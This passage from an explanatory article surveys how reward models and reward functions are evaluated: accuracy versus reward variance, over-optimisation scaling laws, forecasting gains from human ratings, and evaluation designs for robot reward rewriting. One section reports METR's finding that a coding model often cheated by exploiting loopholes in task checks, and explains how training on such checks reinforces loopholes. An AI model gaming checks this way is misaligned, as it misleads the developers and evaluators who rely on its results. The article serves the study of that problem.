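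Developers then test the reward model on pairs they kept out of training. Its accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. If there are no ties, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient over the same pairs is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a coefficient of 0.5.

Public benchmarks rank reward models by accuracy. One of them, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct response among four, so guessing would score 25%. The best reward model averaged 84% but scored only 66% on instructions such as answering without the letter "u".

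### How far accuracy predicts the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data, but randomly reversed a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For every pairing, they measured the proxy's accuracy against the standard and then optimised one policy for the proxy and another for the standard. If the first policy improved by 3 points on the standard and the second by 4, the result was 0.75. (They use this ratio as an estimate of regret, although a higher value means a better policy.)

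They optimised using best-of-*n* sampling and PPO. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* responses from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, changes the model itself. The rank correlation between accuracy and the result was 0.75 for best-of-*n* and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. With PPO, the policy trained on the most accurate proxy had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52, about what it would have got by coming second every time.

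The choice of test pairs also affected how well accuracy predicted the result. For PPO, accuracy predicted it best when each pair contained a very good response and a middling one. For best-of-*n*, pairs of a middling and a poor response worked better. Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further towards highly rated responses, so the reward model's mistakes on those responses do more harm. This fits the theory of error-regret mismatch, in which a test on existing data misses the reward model's errors on behaviour that becomes common only through training.

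Malik and colleagues found a similar split between the two methods. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from a fixed language model, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result on these tasks was 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Very low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to similarly good policies, provided that they suited the training setup.

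Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies when they came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself. The benchmark measures only the reward model, but the result of training also depends on the policy, just as a robot reward's optimisability depends on the learning algorithm.

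### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. This is enough for best-of-*n*, where a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best response available. Reinforcement learning also uses the distance between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this distance by the reward variance. For a prompt *x* and a policy π, it is

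$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\right)^2\right]$$

where *y* and *y′* are two independent responses from the policy. The variance is low when the responses that the policy is likely to give all get nearly the same reward.

Suppose a language model gives a good answer half the time and a bad answer the other half. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 0.80 and 0.20. Both have an accuracy of 100%, but a policy-gradient update is proportional to the difference between the two rewards, so the first update is 60 times as large with the second reward model.

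Razin and colleagues prove that training cannot speed up quickly enough after a slow start to avoid the problem. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the initial variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times lower makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the true reward and the one used in training.

They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. With 100 possible responses, imagine a reward model that puts one good response far above the others and ranks all the rest backwards. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs include the good response, so its accuracy is 2%. Training on it nonetheless makes the good response common quickly, as long as the policy already gives it now and then. (This proof, unlike the bound on time, assumes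 a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every response.)

The starting policy matters for the same reason. A reward model that singles out one good response produces rewards with high variance for a policy that often gives this response, and almost no variance for a policy that rarely does. The ranking of reward models can therefore change when the language model changes.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using several reward models. A separate, high-quality reward model supplied the true reward as a substitute for human preferences. Five reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. Another was the true reward with its scores closer together but in the same order. Multiplying all rewards by 10 would multiply their variance by 100, so the researchers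 first put the rewards on a common scale.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% of prompts with the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
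| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy's true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

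The negative correlation comes from a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate and slow, so it does not mean that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues also found that longer training on a learned reward model made the true reward level off sooner, and that it could eventually fall. A more accurate reward model can yield a worse policy after a short training run, but the ranking may reverse with longer training.

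A second experiment, with public reward models, showed that high variance was not enough either. The model with the highest variance for every starting policy produced the largest increase in its own score, but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate. In the terms used for robots, this reward was easy to optimise but poorly aligned, whereas the squeezed reward was perfectly aligned but hard to optimise.

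The two studies disagree somewhat about which responses to test on. Razin and colleagues found that reward models trained a policy poorly when they had high accuracy on other models' responses but low accuracy on the policy's own. Wen, Lou and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own responses. For PPO, those responses gave the highest correlation of the five sources they tried (0.65), but the lead was small compared with the uncertainty. For best-of-*n*, the original benchmark responses did better.

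### When the reward rises and quality falls

Researchers call the later decline in true quality over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it systematically. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

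The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If *K* is the KL divergence between the optimised and the original policy, and *d* is its square root, the change in gold score was approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. In the second, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-*n* after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

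Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty, the safeguard in Gans's analysis, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

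Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in true quality. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so true quality still rises, but more slowly. For true quality to fall, the proxy must have another kind of error, such as overrating a response style that is rare at first. A reward model's accuracy is not enough to identify which kind of error it has. For proxies of similar accuracy, Wen, Lou and colleagues found hardly any decline when they used one of their ten models as the standard, but a clear decline when they used another.

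Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimise, and that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fits their results too. The paper uses GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

### How much optimisation the data can support

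The 2022 study varied the number of comparisons but did not find a clear law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a limit of *K* on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues model training as a selection problem. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and suits a given prompt with probability *p*. A set of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt. On average, the best of *m* draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log *m*) above the mean, which limits the gain however a developer uses the comparisons. A separate argument limits the gain to σ√(2*K*). They prove that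 some choice of comparisons and proxy comes within a constant factor of these limits.

A developer should therefore let *K* grow in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. If *K* is smaller than this, the policy improves less than the data allows, and if it is larger, the data can support no further gain and the developer risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, improvement also grows slowly with data. By this formula, doubling the gain that ten relevant comparisons can support takes about 10,000 comparisons.

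The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest true reward that best-of-*n* reached with each proxy, using up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*.

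The exact form is less certain than these figures suggest. For the smallest proxy, log *M* without the square root explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than the proposed law. The square root fit the larger proxies better when labels had no noise. The experiments used no human labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. They also used the true reward to find each peak, so a developer who has only the proxy would know how the peak should grow with more data but not where it is.

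### Forecasting the gain from human ratings

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, published in October, address this more practical question with real human ratings. Their method, PACE, takes a few hundred items that several people have rated and forecasts how much human-rated quality will change if a developer optimises gently for a given proxy. The forecast is

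$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{K} + BK$$

This has the same shape as the 2022 formula for best-of-*n*, with *A* in place of α and *B* in place of −β. The difference is that Gao and colleagues fitted their constants to the results of optimisation, while PACE calculates them beforehand. If *J* is an item's human rating minus the average and *Z* is its proxy score in standard deviations from the mean, then

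$$A = \sqrt{2}\,\mathbb{E}[JZ], \qquad B = \mathbb{E}[JZ^2] - \tfrac{2}{3}\,\mathbb{E}[JZ]\,\mathbb{E}[Z^3]$$

*A* is large when the proxy's scores go up and down with the ratings. The first part of *B* is negative when items with extreme proxy scores tend to be worse than average, and the second part corrects for a lopsided distribution of proxy scores. Two proxies can correlate equally with human ratings but differ in *B*.

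Choi and colleagues calculated the constants from 30% of the items in each dataset and tested the forecasts on the rest. The data were ratings of summaries, translations and stories, and the proxy was either one person's ratings or GPT-4o's scores. On the summaries, at *K* = 0.10, the forecast was off by an average of 0.017 for a typical gain of 0.215. Including *B* reduced the error by 22–34% on three of the four tests, but on the stories the improvement was too small to be sure of. A forecast based only on how consistent the ratings were did much worse.

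These results cover values of *K* only up to 0.10, which is very gentle optimisation. Choosing the better of just two responses usually gives a *K* of about 0.19. Gans's three-output example, where *A* is 0.194 and *B* is −0.008, shows what happens at larger values of *K*. At *K* = 0.10, the formula predicts a gain in acceptability of 0.061, and the true gain is 0.059. At *K* = 2.3 (λ = 0.005), it predicts an acceptability of 1.02, which is impossible for a probability, while the true value has fallen to 0.55. The formula misses this fall because the original model produces output 3 so rarely that the output barely affects either constant.

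Choi and colleagues do not claim to predict the eventual fall. They also trained one small language model and compared its improvement with the best gain possible at the same KL divergence. The model achieved about half of that gain, as measured by a second reward model, so even a correct forecast of the gain a proxy allows can overstate the gain from training. Human ratings are also limited by how well raters can check the outputs, as the dispute over unintended sophistry showed.

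### What counts as success for a coding agent

A program can often check a coding agent's work, but the check is still a proxy for human judgement, because an agent can pass it in a way that the person who set the task would reject. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, encountered this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

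METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. This is the time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time, not how long the agent can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR estimates it from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). R&D World lists the estimates under this rule and two alternatives.

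| Runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

The lowest estimate counts only rule-abiding solutions as successes. It suits someone who wants to know how often the agent will do the work as asked, but it may understate what the agent can do, because an agent that took a shortcut might also have solved the task honestly. The highest estimate counts anything that passes the check as a success, so it mixes programming skill with skill at getting past the check. It is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

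Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that the remaining runs are representative. They were not, because this removed the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model at this level. As a result, the upper end of the confidence interval is almost 900 times the lower end. METR did not consider any of the estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. All of them also depend on METR's ability to detect cheating, since a run that exploits an unnoticed loophole counts as a success under every rule.

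OpenAI had given METR access to the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication. The approval requirement warrants some caution about what the post leaves out, although the post's central finding is unflattering to OpenAI.

A check can also reject good work. For example, a task may require a function that reports invalid input, while the hidden test accepts only an exact error message that is not given in the task. A correct solution with different wording then fails. Similarly, ROSETTA's generated checks could fail a robot over a one-centimetre difference that its user would not have noticed.

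The two kinds of error can offset each other in the overall pass rate. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 coding tasks, 15 of them through loopholes, and the tests wrongly reject 10 correct solutions. The agent has really solved 55 tasks, so the reported 60% is close to the truth even though the tests were wrong about 25 tasks. The errors no longer offset each other if a developer uses the same tests as a reward, because training makes the 15 loopholes more likely and discourages the 10 correct solutions.

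## How to design an evaluation that tells the two apart

A reported pass rate can be roughly accurate even when the tests pass some incorrect solutions and fail some correct ones, because these errors can cancel out. To separate optimisability from alignment, an evaluator needs comparisons whose results differ depending on whether the reward specifies the wrong goal or training fails to reach the right one.

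### A success check written first

If someone writes the success check before the reward and hides the check from the reward's author, a reward that keeps the old goal can no longer pass by being scored with the old check. The check then detects wrong goals as well as failed training, although a low score doesn't show which occurred. Lee and colleagues relied on checks that came with their benchmarks. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) makes this separation part of the problem. The reward's author gets a description of the desired behaviour in words, and the fitness function that scores the finished policy is available only during evaluation.

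Qian and colleagues study long tasks in which people care which subtasks an agent does, in what order and how. Designers write one reward for completing the task and reuse it. Each new description of the behaviour people want adds a reward for choosing subtasks and another for carrying them out. An agent trained on the sum can ignore the description and still collect the reward for completing the task, so task completion isn't evidence that it followed the description.

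The main drawback is the labour, because every new request needs its own check. At ten minutes per check, ROSETTA's 116 requests would take about 19 hours. The check's author can also misread the request, or fail to forbid a throw that nobody expected. The requester could reduce the risk of misreading by marking a few end positions as acceptable or unacceptable before training starts. A search that tries hundreds of rewards against one check will tend to find rewards that exploit the check's gaps, so it is safer to score the final policy with a second check that the search didn't use.

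### The old reward as a control

An evaluator can also resubmit the prior reward unchanged as a candidate for the request, and give it the same training, selection and ratings as the real candidates. This shows whether a reward can score highly without reflecting the request. For example, if a new reward passes its generated check in 95% of rollouts and the prior reward passes the same check in 94%, the check barely distinguishes the requested behaviour from the old behaviour.

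The control requires one extra training run per request, or three if the system trains three variants and keeps the best. Running the old policy on the new check takes much less compute, but it doesn't show what retraining would do, and a retrained policy can behave differently from the old one when two routes are almost equally good.

It also provides a baseline for satisfaction. When a user picks a favourite from three retrained copies of the old reward, the favourite may look better than the previous video by chance. If users say they are more satisfied in 60% of such cases, a satisfaction rate of 86% for a new system is less impressive than it seems.

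The unchanged reward can be the right answer to a correction, so a tie with the control is not always bad. A trivial change to the check can also make the comparison with the control misleading. If the model moves the goal by 8 centimetres when the user asked for 20, the new reward may beat the control on the new check and still be wrong.

The case for this control rests mainly on argument, but related comparisons exist. *Residual Reward Models* includes policies trained on the starting reward alone, which shows how much the learned correction adds. The equivalent in Qian and colleagues' setting would set the newly designed rewards to zero and train on the task reward alone.

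The control is most informative for requests that the old behaviour cannot satisfy. An evaluator can find them by running the old policy on the requester's check and keeping the requests on which it almost never passes. A high score on that check then can't come from the old behaviour. Gaits provide ready-made pairs of an old behaviour and a new request. For example, the legs on the same side move together in a pace but not in a trot, so a robot that keeps trotting when asked to pace has the wrong coordination, however steadily it moves. Sadikoglu and colleagues tested both gaits on the same robot but trained each policy from scratch, so they did not use the pair in this way.

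Choosing requests like this takes little effort, but it leaves out most corrections, which made up about a quarter of ROSETTA's requests, so the results apply only to requests that change the task. A robot can also abandon the old behaviour without doing what was asked, for example by pushing the ball to the left instead of the right.

### Three rewards with four scores each

The next table shows the results of several checks for the request "Move to the right, one target's width", using invented numbers. The ball moves only along the left–right line, and the user would accept it within 0.05 metres of the point 0.20 metres to the right of the target's centre. The small edit moves the goal 0.08 metres to the right, and the full rewrite moves it 0.20 metres. Each reward's own check passes when the ball is within 0.10 metres of that reward's goal. Satisfaction is the user's average rating, from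 0 to 100, of ten rollouts drawn at random.

| Reward | Its own check | Old check | Requester's check | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior reward, unchanged | 95% | 95% | 0% | 10 |
| Small edit | 90% | 70% | 5% | 40 |
| Full rewrite | 60% | 5% | 50% | 70 |

The unchanged reward does best and the full rewrite does worst when each reward is judged by its own check. The requester's check and the satisfaction ratings reverse that order, so a system that selects by each reward's own check would keep the reward the user likes least. The user gives the small edit some credit because the ball now stops visibly further to the right, although it hardly ever stops where they asked.

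The old check measures how much of the old behaviour remains. A high score is bad for this request, though it would be good for a correction.

An evaluator can find out why a reward failed by comparing its own check with the requester's and then reading the code to see where it puts the goal.

| Its own check | Requester's check | Goal in the code | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Wrong | Specification |
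| Low | Low | Right | Training |
| Low | Low | Wrong | Both |
| Low | High | Right | The generated check is too strict |

The unchanged reward and the small edit are failures of specification, because training reached the goals they encode. The full rewrite is mainly a failure of training, since 40 of 100 rollouts miss the goal by more than the 10 centimetres its own check allows. Another 10 pass that check but fail the user's, which allows only 5 centimetres. A reward that put the goal on the left by mistake, and whose policy reached it in only 30% of rollouts, would have both faults, and correcting the direction would probably still leave a robot that usually misses.

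Training for longer helps test the diagnosis. With twice the budget, the full rewrite might rise from 60% to 85% on its own check and from 50% to 75% on the requester's. The unchanged reward might rise from 95% to 99% on its own check but would stay at 0% on the requester's. The small edit could do worse on the requester's check, because its 5% there comes from balls that overshoot its goal by at least 7 centimetres, and more accurate training would remove these overshoots.

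### Reading the code and rating the videos

Experts who read a reward function can find a wrong goal without training a policy, and can also find faults that the videos don't show. For example, the walking reward in *Residual Reward Models* penalised speeds above 1 metre per second, but a video of a robot walking at 0.8 metres per second wouldn't reveal the penalty.

Srivastava and colleagues asked roboticists to read the code and judge, among other things, whether it left out part of the plan and whether it contained common-sense errors. They call relying on experts a key limitation and suggest that automatic measures might be cheaper and more objective. Readers also make mistakes. In the study by Muslimani and colleagues, many researchers could not tell from four numbers which reward would train the better agent.

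An evaluator could make the reading more reliable by removing comments from the code, because a plausible comment can make a mistake look deliberate. Before seeing the request, the reader would write down where the robot should end up according to the code. Someone else would compare that answer with the request. The evaluator could also include the prior reward among the new ones, without telling readers, to check whether they notice that nothing has changed. These refinements follow from the failures described earlier and still need testing.

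Reading doesn't show whether the behaviour looks right, so people also have to watch the robot. When annotators rate policies that they chose themselves, as in ROSETTA, the ratings benefit from the choice. Blind rating by other people removes this advantage. Sadikoglu and colleagues used it, with the videos in random order, and calculated the share of preferences for their own system as

$$P = \frac{W}{W + L}$$

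where *W* is the number of wins and *L* the number of losses. Because this leaves out ties, 6 wins, 4 losses and 90 ties would give 60%, although most raters saw no difference. A report of such a preference should therefore include the number of ties.

Outside raters cost money and know only the words of the request. That is enough to judge a trot, which has an agreed meaning, but it wouldn't have been enough for the ROSETTA user who cared more about a gentle push than about where the ball ended up. An outsider might reasonably have preferred a robot that got the ball next to the bin. To keep the requester as the judge, an evaluator could have them rate all the policies, including the unchanged control, in random order before choosing one. The requester would then rate a new rollout of the chosen policy, so that one lucky video doesn't determine the score.

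Judge models can rate far more videos than people can. Using one model to guide the search and another for the final ratings detects policies that have improved only by the first model's ratings. The extra ratings need few resources compared with training. The two models are less independent when they come from the same developer, as in the study by Lee and colleagues. Sadikoglu and colleagues also hid the reward code and training curves from their three judge models, and gave them simulator data on whether the robot had fallen.

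Separate judges can still miss the same error. The three models gave LAPP's pace an average of 4.17 out of 5, although its measured accuracy was 7.5%. As with the trot, the wrong speed or early falls could explain part of the gap. Mixing in videos with known faults, such as a trot labelled as a pace, would show whether the judges can detect them.

### Splitting the results by type of request

An overall average depends on the mix of requests. For example, suppose system A always returns the old reward and satisfies the user on 80% of corrections but only 10% of requests that change the task, while system B satisfies the user on 70% of both. If 90% of the test requests are corrections, A scores higher, at 73% to B's 70%. If only 25% are corrections, A drops to 27.5% and B stays at 70%.

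Reporting corrections and changes separately reveals when a system succeeds by leaving the reward unchanged. Separate reporting revealed this when Srivastava and colleagues tested ROSETTA without its grounding module.

Dividing the requests by type makes each estimate less precise. With 30 requests of one type and a satisfaction rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. A narrower type may contain only ten requests, which makes the margin wider. A researcher who defines the types after seeing the results can also choose ones that make the system look good, so it is better to have someone classify the requests before training starts.

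### Why two averages do not give the joint share

Even within one type of request, a high success rate and a high satisfaction rate may come from different requests. ROSETTA's headline figures are an 87% success rate and 86% satisfaction. For the sake of the calculation, treat both as shares of the same 100 requests. If *s* is the successful share and *a* the satisfying share, the share *j* that is both must satisfy

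$$\max(0,\; s + a - 1) \;\le\; j \;\le\; \min(s, a)$$

With *s* = 0.87 and *a* = 0.86, *j* can be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.86. The two extremes look like this:

| Result | Least overlap | Greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Successful and satisfying | 73 | 86 |
| Successful only | 14 | 1 |
| Satisfying only | 13 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 13 |

Of the 100 requests, 13 are unsuccessful and 14 are unsatisfying. If these groups don't overlap, 73 requests are both successful and satisfying. If they overlap as much as possible, 86 are. The averages are therefore compatible with correlations between success and satisfaction ranging from slightly negative (−0.16) to almost perfectly positive (0.96). If success and satisfaction were independent, about 75 requests would be both successful and satisfying.

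The right repair depends on how much the failed checks and the unhappy users overlap. With the least overlap, 14 requests passed the check but left the user unhappy, which suggests wrong goals or a poor manner. Another 13 failed the check but satisfied the user, which suggests that the checks are too strict. With the greatest overlap, nearly every unhappy user had a robot that failed its check, so training is a natural place to look first, although the goal could also be wrong.

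ROSETTA's real figures are harder to combine, because the 87% is an average of success rates and the two figures can describe different policies. Of the policies annotators chose, 73% had a success rate of at least 50%. (That this matches the lower limit above is a coincidence.) If this figure covers the same requests as the 86%, the formula implies that between 59% and 73% of requests ended with a policy that passed its check at least half the time and left the annotator more satisfied.

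Researchers who have both scores for every request can calculate the joint share without collecting more data. The joint share can still mislead if the check and the rating are both wrong on the same request, for example when the generated check is too lenient and the user sees one lucky rollout. It also depends on the minimum success rate that counts as a success, which researchers should choose in advance.

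### A simulated user with a known true reward

All these designs use people, or checks that people wrote, to represent what the user wanted. Another option is to simulate the user with a program. The researchers pick a reward function to treat as the true one and hide it from the system under test. The simulated user prefers whichever rollout earns more true reward, sometimes with random errors.

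Because the true reward is known, the researchers can measure failures of specification and training separately. Let $J^{*}$ be the average true return, $\pi^{*}$ the best policy under the true reward, $\pi_R$ the best policy for the reward *R* that the system produced, and $\hat{\pi}$ the policy that training on *R* actually found. The regret of $\hat{\pi}$ is then

$$J^{*}(\pi^{*}) - J^{*}(\hat{\pi}) = \underbrace{J^{*}(\pi^{*}) - J^{*}(\pi_R)}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{J^{*}(\pi_R) - J^{*}(\hat{\pi})}_{\text{training}}$$

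Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in their study of reward repair, call a reward misspecified when its optimal policy earns less true return than the best available policy, that is, when the specification term is above zero.

Suppose the true reward for the ball robot is 1 for passing the requester's check and 0 otherwise, and the best available policy passes 95% of the time. If that policy is also optimal for the full rewrite, all of the rewrite's 45-point loss comes from training. All of the unchanged reward's 95-point loss comes from specification. A robot trained perfectly on the small edit would never pass the check, so the edit's specification loss is 95 points. Its training loss is −5 points because inaccurate pushes sometimes send the ball to the right place by accident.

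In realistic tasks, nobody knows the exact optimal policy for each reward. Training for much longer can approximate it, but this takes a lot of compute. Researchers can also train a policy on the true reward with the usual amount of training. If the resulting policy also fails, the task may be too hard for the algorithm.

### EARS

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses a known true reward to test EARS, a method that builds a reward without running any policy in the environment. This is useful when rollouts are slow or dangerous.

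One language model plays the person with a stake in the outcome and another plays a facilitator. They discuss the task and agree on a small set of measurable features. For pandemic rules, these might include the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the current restrictions. The models write each feature as code and guess the range of its total over a rollout.

EARS then creates rollouts by drawing a random total for each feature from its range. A person, a model or a simulated user compares these rollouts in pairs, such as a long, strict lockdown with few critical cases against looser rules with more critical cases. The rollouts in each pair differ in at most two features, and EARS picks the pairs on which the reward functions it is still considering disagree most. The final reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights determined by the comparisons.

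The researchers tested EARS on the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks from the study of reward repair, with two true rewards for each task. They scored the results with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on 500 real rollouts. For comparison, they had Gemini 3 write reward code directly, given no description of the objective, a realistic description or a highly detailed one.

On the insulin task that put health first, direct prompting scored 0.16 without a description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the detailed one. When Gemini used the realistic description to compare made-up rollouts for EARS, the resulting reward scored 0.85. EARS did better than direct prompting in most settings but worse on one of the traffic rewards. These scores are averages of only three runs.

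The version without a description works like the unchanged-reward control, because it shows how high a reward can score when its author knows nothing about the particular objective. When average speed was the true reward for traffic, direct prompting scored 0.67 without a description and 0.94 with the realistic one. Direct prompting could therefore achieve much of the 0.94 without the description, although the 0.67 varied considerably between runs.

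### What the simulated user leaves out

A simulated user can supply thousands of comparisons for free and give the same answers every time. In one version of the EARS experiment, it made 2,000 noisy comparisons. The true rewards apply to real rollouts, so the researchers had to translate them into judgements about made-up ones. They fitted this translation to the same 500 rollouts they later used for scoring, so information about the test reached EARS through the simulated user and may have raised its scores. The experiments in which Gemini made the comparisons don't have this problem.

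The 500 rollouts came from policies at various stages of training on the true reward. They may include few of the strange behaviours that a faulty reward would encourage, so a reward with a high coefficient could still produce a bad policy. The researchers did not train policies on the EARS rewards because training was expensive and finding optimal policies was intractable. They also say they focused on aligned rewards rather than on rewards that can train policies. The scores are therefore evidence of alignment and not of optimisability.

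Researchers can also choose a poor objective as the known true reward. One of the "true" rewards for traffic is the average speed of all vehicles, which was the faulty proxy that led cars to block the on-ramp in the earlier study of reward repair. Direct prompting with the detailed description reproduced this objective exactly, scoring a perfect 1.00, but the resulting reward is still misaligned with the interests of drivers stuck on the ramp.

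The realistic descriptions are also unusually complete. A language model wrote them from a summary of the true reward, so the pandemic description includes a warning against tightening restrictions when infections are low. An official might think of this problem only after watching a policy tighten restrictions at such a time. EARS's simulated user also never gives vague, colloquial feedback, changes its mind or grows tired. The researchers name a study with domain experts as a next step, partly because it is unclear whether people can reason about made-up rollouts that may be physically impossible.

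One compromise combines real language with a known answer. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* pairs requests that people wrote about flights with the preferences behind them, and tests whether the inferred reward picks the best option in new situations. Choosing a flight from a list involves no difficult training, so this tests only alignment. For the ball robot, an evaluator could show people a picture with the ball in a new position and ask them to request that position in their own words. The evaluator would know the goal exactly and could train policies to test optimisability too. But the evaluator would have chosen the goal, so the test would not cover users who are unsure what they want until they see the robot move.
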